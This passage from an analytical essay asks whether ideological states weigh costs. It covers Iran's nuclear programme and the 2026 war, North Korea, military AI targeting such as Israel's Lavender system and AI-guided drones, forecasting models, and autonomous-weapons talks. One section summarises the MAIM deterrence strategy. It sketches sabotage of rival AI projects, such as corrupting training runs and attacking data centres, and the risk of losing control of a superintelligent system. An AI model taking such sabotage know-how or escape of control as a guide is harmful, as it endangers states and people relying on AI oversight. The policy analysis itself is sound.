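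In August 2002, a dissident group revealed two secret Iranian nuclear sites. The United States invaded neighbouring Iraq the following spring, and in September 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave Iran until the end of October to correct its failures to report nuclear work. Iran then agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections.

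American intelligence agencies later concluded with high confidence that Iran had also halted its nuclear weapons programme that autumn, primarily in response to international pressure. In their National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, a joint assessment for policymakers, they inferred that Iran's decisions were "guided by a cost-benefit approach".

The finding surprised almost everyone because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) pointed out, the same agencies had judged with high confidence in 2005 that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, objected that the public summary left out the evidence for the change. Still, the finding has held up fairly well. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, reports that senior officials repeated the main findings until early 2012 and that newer information tended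 to confirm them. In 2015 the IAEA also concluded that Iran's coordinated weapons effort took place before the end of 2003, although some activities continued until 2009.

However, the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as only weapon design and secret work on uranium, and a footnote excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. Producing the fuel is usually the hardest part of building a bomb, so Iran could halt the programme in this sense and still move closer to a bomb. The agencies also thought, with moderate confidence, that persuading Iran's leaders to give up on eventually building nuclear weapons would be difficult, according to the extract in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran’s Nuclear Weapons*.

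The pressure on Iran in 2003 was also mostly not economic. Its leaders had reason to fear isolation and perhaps an American invasion, but the UN did not impose sanctions over the programme until December 2006. In the deployment rule, that fear reduces the security gain and leaves the economic cost unchanged. The 2007 estimate is therefore good evidence that Iran's rulers weigh consequences, but poor evidence that economic costs restrain them.

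### The 2015 agreement

Economic pressure became severe only later. Iran restarted enrichment in 2006 and kept adding centrifuges through several rounds of UN sanctions. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, American sanctions made it hard for other buyers to pay, and Iran's oil exports fell by more than half. The policy analysts Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour estimated in 2013 that the nuclear programme had cost the country well over $100 billion in lost oil revenue and foreign investment. Iran's only power reactor supplied about 2% of the country's electricity.

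In July 2015 Iran agreed to give up 98% of its enriched uranium and about two-thirds of its centrifuges in return for sanctions relief. This is the best evidence that economic loss can restrain Iran's rulers. The election of the more moderate Hassan Rouhani in 2013 probably helped, but American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman since 2012, when Iran still had a hard-line president. Ali Khamenei, who had to approve those meetings, was supreme leader both before and after the election.

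The United States had changed its position too, from demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether to accepting limited enrichment on Iranian soil. Iran's officials had long called enrichment a national right, so they got a concession on principle as well as money. As with the Israeli and Palestinian leaders whom Atran and Axelrod interviewed, we can't tell whether the concession or the money would have worked alone.

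Those who think doctrine overrode economic loss can point to the years Iran held out under sanctions before 2012. Others can answer that the early sanctions were mild and that Iran gave way within three years of the severe ones, which suggests calculation. The order of events also fits Naghavi and Pignataro's model, which Iran inspired.

The United States left the agreement in 2018 while Iran was complying with it, and restored its sanctions. Iran waited a year before it began exceeding the limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90% that weapons usually need.

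### From threshold to attack

By 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. Its leaders had chosen to stop just short of building one, hoping to get some of the deterrence without the penalties. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes how they used this position after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023.

In spring 2024, Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if Israel crossed certain lines. Israel then weakened Iran's allies in the region, and in October 2024 it destroyed Iran's best air defences and much of its capacity to make missile fuel. Iran threatened less after that, although one might expect a fanatical government to threaten more as its position worsened. Its leaders apparently saw that talk of a bomb could provoke an attack they could no longer resist. The head of the nuclear programme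 stressed to the press how long it would take to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Iran's leaders also continued to enrich uranium and secretly expanded research that would shorten the path to a weapon. That research became a major reason for Israel's attack in June 2025, which the United States joined. Iran's leaders had weighed the risks carefully but still misjudged them. According to Zimmt, they had believed that Israel wanted to strike the nuclear sites but could not do so effectively, and that the United States could do so but did not want to.

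Being attacked can change a ruler's decision even if the ruler's values stay the same. Suppose Iran's ruler considers only the regime's security, not doctrine or money. A finished bomb would add 10 to that security, and an attack would take away 20. If Iran tries to build a bomb, there is a 60% chance that its enemies find out and attack before it is ready, so trying is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8. A ruler who expects peace in return for holding back values that choice at 0, and so holds back. After an attack, the same ruler may expect a 50% chance of another one even without a bomb. Holding back is then worth 0.5 × −20 = −10, which is worse than −8, so the ruler tries.

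Some Iranian politicians have made much the same argument. After the April 2026 ceasefire, a member of parliament quoted by Zimmt said that Iran should finish a nuclear bomb because it had already suffered the consequences of having one. Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister, said in October 2025 that he would have supported building one in the 1990s if he had known what was coming.

Opponents of an Iranian bomb also give mostly practical reasons. They argue that Pakistan's arsenal has not prevented clashes with India or repeated requests for loans, that Iran has no submarines from which to retaliate after a first strike, and that any attempt to build a bomb would bring another attack. Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a former commander of the Basij militia, wrote that Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons was not enough to persuade their supporters, so he gave other arguments. Some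 of these statements may be cover for secret work, as Zimmt warns, but Iranian officials would be unlikely to choose these arguments as cover if they thought practical consequences were irrelevant.

The decree is the clearest doctrinal restraint in this case, and it appears to be weakening. The February 2026 strikes killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reports that American intelligence agencies think the son is more interested in a bomb than his father was. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports that he wants a warhead that would fit on a long-range missile. If these reports are right, fear of attack is overriding a religious ban, which is the opposite of what the claim about ideological states would lead us to expect.

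### The war that began in February 2026

The UN restored its sanctions on Iran in September 2025, the currency collapsed that December, and protests over the economy became the January uprising. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, during negotiations over its nuclear programme.

Iran answered by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and by blocking most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. It agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Iran held out for nine weeks, then signed a memorandum on 17 June under which both sides lifted their blockades. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. The United States imposed a second blockade six days later, and it was still in force in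 early December.

Iran's economic losses have been enormous. Its output between late March and late June was 10.1% lower than a year earlier, according to official statistics in Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran economy contracts during US war* (2026). *Iran survived 3 months of war. Can it survive the aftermath?* (Hussain, 2026) puts the damage at $270 billion, more than three-quarters of Iran's annual output before the war, and the number of people newly in poverty at 4 million. The International Monetary Fund projects a 7.6% contraction for 2026 as a whole, according to IranOilGas Network's *IMF projects 7.6% contraction in Iran’s economy in 2026*.

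Much of this loss came from bombing, which Iran's rulers did not choose. To judge how they weigh losses, we would need to know how much their own decisions added, and the national figures don't separate that from the bomb damage. The period of the 10.1% fall also includes most of the 88-day internet shutdown. The July decision is probably the most informative, because the rulers risked another blockade when they already knew what one would cost.

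Ideology may explain why Iran has defied two much stronger enemies at ruinous expense, since its official doctrine calls for resistance to the United States and Israel. But Iran may also have been calculating its interests. Zimmt found that people in Tehran had come to see control of the Strait of Hormuz, rather than the nuclear option, as the country's main strategic asset, because it lets Iran affect energy prices worldwide. Attacking ships could therefore be a costly way of bargaining. Iran's leaders also doubted that concessions would save them. Khamenei often pointed to Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and lost power in 2011 to rebels with Western air support.

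The calculation reading is the better of the two, mainly because a government that refused to bargain would not have signed the June memorandum. But the memorandum also promised an end to the fighting, so signing it does not prove that economic loss motivated the rulers. If they were calculating, they probably gave far more weight to their chances of survival than to the economy.

In early December, US economic pressure on Iran had still not produced the result Washington wanted. Observers cited by Bezhan in *Iran Lurching Toward 'Severe Economic Collapse' As War Takes Its Toll* think the United States is betting that economic pain will force Iran to capitulate. The Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, expects Iran's economy to shrink by 9% but doubts that this will win strategic concessions (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Report casts doubt on US economic pressure forcing Iranian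 concessions*).

The United States has also absorbed losses without ending the war. By November the Pentagon estimated US military spending on the war at $48.3 billion. That is less than 0.2% of annual American output, but the closure of the strait also raised fuel prices and the cost of living around the world. That month the Republican Party lost control of Congress, partly because of the war. Voters therefore punished an elected government for its decision, but more than eight months after it attacked.

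### North Korea's bombs and drones

Supporters of an Iranian bomb often cite North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and which nobody has attacked. Its people suffered greatly for those weapons. The researchers Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate that a famine in the 1990s killed between 600,000 and 1 million people. They also found that in 1999 the government cut commercial grain imports while buying 40 fighter jets from Kazakhstan. Foreign aid was feeding part of the population by then, so donors were in effect helping to pay for the jets.

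Still, North Korea has bargained over its nuclear programme. In 1994 it froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed about eight years later, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006. In 2016 and 2017 the UN banned most of the country's exports. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close the main nuclear complex if the United States agreed to lift most of those sanctions. President Trump refused because Kim would have kept his existing bombs and other nuclear sites.

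So sanctions gave Kim a reason to offer something. But he has never proposed concrete terms for giving up the bombs themselves, and a 2022 law declares the country's nuclear status irreversible. He may hold the arsenal sacred, or he may believe that he would not survive long without it. No foreign government has been able to test which is true, because none can credibly promise to protect him once he has disarmed, which is the commitment problem in Fearon's model.

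North Korea's response to Covid suggests that it will accept large economic losses for goals other than weapons. In 2020 the government sealed its border, and trade with China, its main partner, fell by about 80%. The 2017 sanctions had roughly halved that trade. The government was willing to damage its economy more than the sanctions had, apparently because it feared an epidemic that its hospitals could not handle.

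North Korea's military AI is much harder to assess. In March and September 2025, state media showed Kim watching tests of attack drones that they described as using AI, and reported that he had made the technology a priority. The photographs show that the drones exist and can hit a target on a test range, but not what software they carry, how well it works against a moving target or how many drones the army has.

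The government has practical reasons to want such drones. Its soldiers faced Ukrainian drones while fighting for Russia from late 2024, and suffered heavy losses. It can also afford them. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025, about a fifth of the first section's estimate of the country's annual military and nuclear spending. That sum would not pay for a leading AI laboratory, but it could buy a great many small computers for drones if smugglers could deliver them.

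### Military AI in use

#### Iran and Russia

Iran's best-known weapon of recent years, the Shahed-136 drone, does not need AI. It flies to coordinates entered before launch and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Iranian commanders have said that some of their missiles use AI, but outsiders have not confirmed what the software does.

Sanctions limit Iran's access to chips, but that is probably not the main reason it relies on simple drones. Most of their targets, such as refineries and air bases, do not move, so satellite navigation is usually enough. AI guidance is more valuable when the target moves or when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. There is no well-documented case of Iran holding back an AI weapon it could afford, whether for economic or religious reasons.

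Russia needs AI guidance more, because both armies jam radio signals heavily along the front in Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses AI to search for and select targets. The agency found a Chinese minicomputer in the drone, built around a module from the American company NVIDIA. Ukraine has a reason to publicise such findings, but the components are physical evidence.

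Western export controls meant to keep such modules out of Russian weapons raise the price and slow delivery, but a module this small is easy to resell through another country. The shortage of skilled people is probably a tighter limit. Russia's digital development minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. Many were escaping mobilisation or the war, so Russia's policy drove away people who could have built these systems. There is no sign that Russia's rulers decided against military AI because of what it would cost the economy.

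#### Israel

The most detailed account of AI in targeting concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender, which rated how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. They said they knew about 10% of its choices were wrong, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

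If the officers are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At a 10% error rate, the list would have contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. The officers also said that the army preferred cheap unguided bombs for junior militants, to save expensive precise ones for more important targets. This is a harsh form of cost-benefit reasoning, in which the army saved staff time and money on munitions while Palestinian civilians suffered the consequences of its errors.

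Doctrine is a weak explanation for why Israel adopted AI targeting tools. The army was already using an AI system to suggest targets during an 11-day war in Gaza in May 2021, before the coalition that brought religious nationalists into senior posts took office in December 2022. Doctrine may have affected how freely the army used the tools after October 2023, but so may the shock of the Hamas attack, which killed about 1,200 people.

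#### Ukraine

Ukraine is poorer than Russia and has put AI into its drones partly to save money. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, because a drone can finish its attack after losing contact with its pilot.

Suppose a drone costs $500 and 15% of drones hit their targets, so each hit costs about $3,300. If a $100 AI module raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit costs $800. A government trying to save money would buy the module, while one that was careless with money might keep losing cheap drones. According to the claim about ideological states, cost limits the use of military AI, but in this example it is a reason to use it.

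#### The United States

The American military has used image-recognition software to help find targets since at least its strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A Central Command official said at the time that the military had also tried software that recommended weapons and the order of attack, but that it often did worse than people. Poor performance limited the use of the recommendation software, and cost had little effect.

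Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Part of the command's stated mission is "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. The world's richest military is applying the same reasoning that is behind Ukraine's modules.

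A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, a legal restraint that Iran's generals don't face in the same form. But according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate the powers already available if Congress does not pass the legislation. This restraint may therefore slow the plan more than it limits what the command can eventually do.

### Threat, wealth or doctrine?

The table compares the six countries. The incomes are approximate, and the last column covers only uses with some public evidence.

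| Country | Annual output per person | Main military threat | AI in weapons or targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $90,000 | Rival powers, none nearby | Finding targets |
| Israel | $60,000 | Armed groups and Iran | Rating people and buildings as targets |
| Russia | $15,000 | War in Ukraine | Some drones that select targets |
| Ukraine | $6,000 | Invasion | Widespread drone guidance |
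| Iran | $4,000 | Israel and the United States | Claims only |
| North Korea | $1,000 | South Korea and the United States | Claims and test footage |

Ideology predicts this pattern poorly. The two states that *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* classes as fanatical have achieved the least, while three elected governments have some of the best-documented systems. Wealth is a better predictor, although Ukraine is an obvious exception because it was invaded. Ukraine and Iran have similar incomes and have both been attacked, but Ukraine can buy Western chips freely and gets money and engineers from its allies, which probably explains much of the difference between them.

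The comparison is biased towards this conclusion in one respect, because we know more about open countries. Israeli officers talked to journalists and Ukrainian companies advertise their products, but an Iranian officer who described a secret targeting system would risk execution. Secrecy may explain some of the difference between the rows.

A state's doctrine can also help create the threats it faces, even if its rulers then respond to those threats sensibly. Iran had working ties with Israel under the shah, and the hostility between them began with the revolution. If doctrine made Iran an enemy of Israel and that enmity led it to build missiles, comparing only equally threatened states will miss part of doctrine's effect.

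### How much a single case can prove

Suppose that before looking at Iran's record, we think its rulers are equally likely to be calculating or doctrinaire. Suppose also that calculating rulers would halt weapons work under pressure 70% of the time, and doctrinaire rulers 40% of the time. The halt of 2003 then raises the probability that they are calculating from 50% to 64%. If they later resume the work under similar pressure, which calculating rulers would do 30% of the time and doctrinaire rulers 60%, the probability falls to 47%, so the two episodes together would barely change our estimate.

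More cases would help, but few governments have faced such a choice, and they watch one another. Iranian leaders, for example, drew lessons from Iraq, Libya, Ukraine and North Korea, so these cases are not independent.

Governments can misread an enemy's motives even when they have satellites and spies. Saddam Hussein's Iraq endured 12 years of sanctions and obstructed inspectors for much of that time. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that he was hiding chemical and biological weapons, although he had none. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, because he feared Iran more than he feared the United States. As a prisoner he had reasons to shape his account, but if it is true, he was trying to deter Iran when he seemed to Washington to be recklessly defiant.

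## Forecasts and agreements that assume rulers count costs

Analysts and diplomats usually have to act before they know what a ruler like Saddam wants. When they forecast what governments will do, try to deter the worst actions and negotiate limits on others, they tend to assume that rulers weigh costs against gains, although those costs are often not economic.

### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts

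The best-known forecasts of this kind come from Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who has made them for companies and the CIA since the 1980s. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), he argues that experts on a country know many facts but have no reliable way of turning them into predictions. He therefore asks experts only for the facts. They estimate the position of each faction with a say in a decision on a numerical scale, along with its influence and its salience, meaning how high a priority the issue is for that faction.

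Suppose a theocracy is deciding how widely to use cameras to enforce a dress code, on a scale from 0 (no cameras) to 100 (cameras on every street). A faction's weight is its influence times its salience (how much it cares about the issue).

| Faction | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic ministers | 20 | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |
| Security services | 80 | 70 | 0.6 | 42 |
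| Clerics | 100 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |

The weights add up to 119, so the weighted median is the position where the running total, counted from the lowest position, passes 59.5. The ministers, at position 20, have a weight of 32, and adding the security services, at 80, brings the total to 74, so the median is 80. The weighted mean, (20 × 32 + 80 × 42 + 100 × 45) / 119, is about 71. The median would beat any other position in a weighted vote, while the mean is closer to a compromise in which everyone gets something.

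This is a simplified first step. The full model then simulates rounds of bargaining in which factions press one another to change position, and the forecast is the position where they settle. A 2009 version added a fourth number, flexibility, which measures how much a faction values agreement over holding its position even if that means defeat. A faction of zealots would get a very low score.

So a forecaster using this method can predict that a theocracy will retreat even if its believers ignore costs, as long as the faction in the middle counts them. The clerics in the example may want cameras everywhere for purely religious reasons. If sanctions raise the ministers' salience to its maximum of 1, their weight rises from 32 to 40, but the median stays at 80. If the security services then start to fear unrest and move from 80 to 50, the median falls to 50, even though the clerics have conceded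 nothing. The clerics could set the median alone only if their weight exceeded 82, the combined weight of the other two factions.

#### How accurate are they?

The method's reputation rests largely on a claim of 90% accuracy. *The New Nostradamus*, a magazine profile, quotes Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, who said that the agency found this rate when it tested the model on scores of issues before the events happened. Feder's fuller findings, as Bueno de Mesquita reports them, are more modest. The model and the experts who supplied its inputs both pointed in the right direction about 90% of the time. The model was more precise, getting the exact outcome right in about 60% of cases, about twice as often as the experts. Feder also found that when the two disagreed, the model was right.

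Philip Tetlock, whose experiments on taboo trade-offs came up earlier, also studies forecasting, and was impressed that Bueno de Mesquita tracked his own accuracy at all. But Tetlock pointed out that being right 90% of the time is no achievement when forecasting dry weather in Phoenix, and that anyone can predict every war by always predicting war. Beating individual experts isn't hard either, since averaging their guesses often does so.

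Bueno de Mesquita replied that the questions were difficult, such as whether the 1991 Soviet coup would succeed. He also tested the model against a forecast that nothing changes. Using only data from 1980, the model predicted the level of democracy in about 100 countries for each year from 1981 to 2008. The no-change forecast was more accurate in the 1980s, but the model was more accurate on almost every measure after 1990.

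This is weaker evidence than it looks. The data were from 1980, but the model was from 2009, when its designer already knew how the period had turned out. Many countries became more democratic after the Cold War, so almost any method that predicted some movement toward democracy would have beaten one that predicted none.

Tests on the European Union are fairer because other researchers entered their own models. Bueno de Mesquita's model did well in 1994, rivals did better in 2006, and a newer version outperformed them in most tests in Bueno de Mesquita (2011), *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, even though one critical variable hardly varied in the data. But European ministers bargaining over regulations are very different from religious zealots, so success there is weak evidence that the model would work for theocracies.

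#### The forecasts for Iran

Two forecasts about Iran come closer. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita predicted that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would lead the country after Khomeini. When Khomeini died five years later, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. The forecast was good because another cleric, Hossein-Ali Montazeri, was Khomeini's official heir for several of the years in between. But both men were already plausible candidates in 1984, when Khamenei was president and Rafsanjani was speaker of parliament.

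In 2009 Bueno de Mesquita predicted that Iran would come close to building a nuclear bomb by about 2010 and then stop. Iran stopped short of a bomb, but took roughly a decade longer than predicted to get near one. A forecast of no change would also have been right that Iran would not build a bomb, and American intelligence agencies had already reported in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work.

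The first forecast was about who would win a struggle for power, so it could come true whether or not the winners cared about Iran's economy. The second is relevant to restraint, but it would have come true whether sanctions, fear of attack or Khamenei's religious decree held Iran back.

### Measuring conviction from speeches

Forecasters usually have to ask an expert how much a ruler values doctrine. *The Calculus of Conviction*, a research topic from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, proposes to infer this from the ruler's own language. The proposal has no results, and it concerns nuclear escalation by "theocratic autocracies", not their use of AI.

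Classic models of deterrence give each outcome a value, such as −100 for losing a city, regardless of how people describe it. The proposal would replace these with "language-based" values, which also depend on how people describe an action. Some experimental evidence supports this idea. People who can take money from a stranger tend to take less when the instructions call it stealing, even though the sums are the same. The researchers would measure ideological sentiment and add it to a forecasting model like Bueno de Mesquita's.

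Suppose a nuclear deal would bring a ruler a material gain of 6. If the ruler sees the deal as surrender, worth −9, the total is −3 and the ruler refuses. If the ruler sees it as shrewd diplomacy, worth 1, the total is 7 and the ruler accepts. A model based only on outcomes would predict acceptance in both cases.

Rulers choose their words, which makes it hard to infer their beliefs from their speeches. In September 2013 Khamenei endorsed "heroic flexibility" in diplomacy, and two years later Iran signed the nuclear agreement. Iranian officials had been meeting Americans secretly since 2012, so he had probably already decided to explore a deal and needed a respectable name for it, though the phrase may instead have made concessions easier for him to accept. If he had already decided, a program that tracked his speeches would have detected that decision, which is useful, but not how much he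 valued doctrine.

Speeches can also mislead forecasters about when a ruler will back down. A model built on Khomeini's speeches would have predicted more war with Iraq until the day in July 1988 when he accepted a ceasefire, which he compared to drinking poison. Rulers in a dispute have a reason to overstate their resolve, as in Fearon's model, and a leader whose followers hold something sacred loses standing if he admits he would compromise on it.

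Changes in rhetoric are easier to measure than to explain. In a separate student thesis at Air University, John Garrison used the language model GPT-4 to score more than two million words of official articles and speeches about the Taiwan Strait, and built a database of escalatory language. To show that such scores reveal preferences, researchers would have to compute them before a series of decisions and check whether they predicted concessions better than sanctions, military threats or a forecast of no change did. Private records would also help. American forces captured recordings of many of Saddam's meetings, which researchers could compare with his public statements at the time.

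Even if the scores are poor guides to decisions, they could help avoid circular labels, because a score based on speeches from before a crisis doesn't depend on how the government later responds to costs.

### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the logic of deterrence to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the first state to build it might dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so rivals would rather disable the project than let it finish. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try to build it. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

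A rival would start by having its spies read the developers' messages. It could then corrupt a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected, openly attack a data centre's cooling or power, and as a last resort bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying data centres would offer little protection, since construction could take three to five times as long and saboteurs could still use hackers and insiders.

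#### What it assumes about rulers

Suppose a successful bid is worth 100 to a ruler, any bid costs the country 20, and rivals have an 85% chance of sabotaging it. Before costs, the bid is worth 15 on average. A ruler with a cost weight of 1 compares 15 with 20 and refrains. One with a weight of 0.5 compares 15 with 10 and goes ahead, as does one with a weight of zero. MAIM's threat of sabotage therefore does not by itself deter rulers who hardly mind wasting money, because they still consider a small chance of success worth having.

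Each attempt by such a ruler still fails 85% of the time. But the chance of at least one success is 28% after two independent attempts and 48% after four, so rivals have to stop every attempt until the ruler runs out of money. Deterrence works better if rivals also threaten something the ruler values. If each act of sabotage comes with retaliation that costs the regime 30 in security, the attempt is worth 15 − 25.5 = −10.5, and even a ruler who gives economic loss a weight of zero refrains. MAIM can therefore restrain rulers who ignore economic loss, but only on the upper rungs of the escalation ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

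MAIM also depends on the saboteur being willing to risk retaliation. Indifference to losses helps here, because a government that everyone believes would risk ruin to stop a rival makes a more credible threat than one that worries about its stock market.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM, like its nuclear model, requires limiting dangerous AI to "rational actors". They do not expect threats to work reliably on what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and would keep advanced chips away from them. They thus partly concede the claim that costs do not restrain ideological states, though they probably concede more than they need to. A ruler can be both rational and devout, and the rulers of North Korea, a pariah state, seem to think hard about their own survival.

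The more troubling case may be a rational government with a strong ideology. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat by communism was worse than the risk of nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race could accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of their own system rather than fall behind. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for the first atomic test at a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. The slogan came from a democracy, and a government that held that view would be hard to deter with any threat short of the defeat it feared.

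#### Critics and replies

In 2025, critics including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation and Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubted that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, they argued, but governments may disagree about when a rival's research has become a bid for dominance. Sabotage may also fail or delay a project only briefly, and an attack on a data centre could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required certainty. They said that rivals can watch for the point at which AI takes over AI research, and that very large data centres are hard to hide.

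Iran's nuclear programme gives the critics some support. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a model for covert sabotage, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within about a year. Iran kept moving closer to a bomb despite years of sabotage and threats, partly because its leaders misjudged the threat, which is different from not caring about it. Rulers with an AI project could make this mistake even more easily, since nobody has yet bombed a data centre to stop such a project.

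### Believers in heavenly reward

Some people think threats cannot deter rulers who expect paradise after death. The historian Bernard Lewis argued in the Wall Street Journal in August 2006 that Iranian leaders who believed the end of the world was near would find mutual destruction attractive. He suggested that Iran might attack Israel on 22 August, a date with religious meaning that year, but no attack took place that day.

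The evidence for this argument comes mostly from individual attackers. Thousands of people have killed themselves in suicide bombings, and some clearly expected a reward. But an organisation needs only a few volunteers. If one person in 10,000 is willing, a population of 10 million contains 1,000 potential bombers. A council of 20 leaders picked at random from that population would have a 0.2% chance of including at least one.

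Theocracies may well promote the devout. But even if 10% of senior clerics would welcome destruction, the chance that a majority of a 20-member council would is less than one in a million, assuming their views are independent. If one man decides alone, the chance is 10%. The argument is therefore most worrying for a state like Afghanistan, where Hibatullah Akhundzada claims the final say. The Taliban said in 2017 that one of his sons had died driving a car bomb into a military base, which suggests that his family's belief is sincere. But he lives in seclusion under guard, and his ministers have overruled him at least once, on a decision about the internet.

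A man willing to die for an Islamic state presumably wants it to survive him. Khomeini ruled in January 1988 that preserving the Islamic government took priority even over prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. Under that doctrine, a leader who got the state destroyed would have sinned, so a threat to the state should matter more to a believer than to a nonbeliever.

Iran's rulers have usually acted as if they count costs. After American aircraft bombed their nuclear sites in June 2025, they fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, but they gave advance warning and nobody died. A government seeking martyrdom would not have given that warning. Economic threats may not work as well, because a fall in output seldom endangers a state as directly as air strikes do.

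### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement provides for no inspections or penalties, and it leaves both countries free to use AI for early warning, intelligence and planning.

The agreement is weak evidence that rulers count costs, because any ruler, whatever his doctrine, will agree to give up a system he didn't want. Neither leader had much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war, and an autocrat has a particular reason not to give away the most important decision he controls.

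Two Cold War treaties are more informative because they required real sacrifices. In 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to limit defences against ballistic missiles, partly to avoid paying for an endless race between missiles and interceptors. Each side could monitor the other by satellite, and both largely complied, although the Soviet Union built one large radar in breach of the treaty and later admitted it. The United States withdrew in 2002. Also in 1972, both countries signed a convention that banned biological weapons but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

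The same party, with the same doctrine, made both decisions. It mostly kept the agreement its rival could monitor and broke the one its rival could not. Limits on military AI would resemble the second agreement because they too would be hard to monitor.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The most recent attempt to agree on such limits ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 states have ratified. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries at the talks agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Governments had by then been discussing these weapons for more than 10 years.

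Most governments wanted more. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots puts the number at 130, with only about a dozen against.

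The United States, Russia and Israel led the resistance. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports their shared argument that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States offered five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, Germany and France took a middle position, proposing negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding. Russia had not publicly stated its position beforehand, but its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The News International attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition.

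The American reasons are the best documented. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) finds three in every American intervention at the preparatory talks:

- The law already demands human judgment where it matters, in telling soldiers from civilians and in weighing the harm to civilians against the military gain.

- Fixed standards would handicap American forces against enemies who ignore them.

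- Commanders and operators remain accountable whatever the machine does.

In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the phrase "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The State Department had earlier given Breaking Defense (2023) another reason to oppose a treaty, that it would hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses in the countries that obeyed it.

None of these reasons concerns the price of the weapons, and none is religious or nationalist. The second reason, lack of trust, can be enough by itself to make a state refuse a ban. Suppose a ban makes a state safer by 3 if its rival also obeys, and less safe by 5 if the rival cheats. Signing is worthwhile only if the state thinks the rival is more than 62.5% likely to obey. A government that weighs every gain and loss will refuse if it puts the chance at 50%, which is a plausible guess because inspectors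 can't easily check software.

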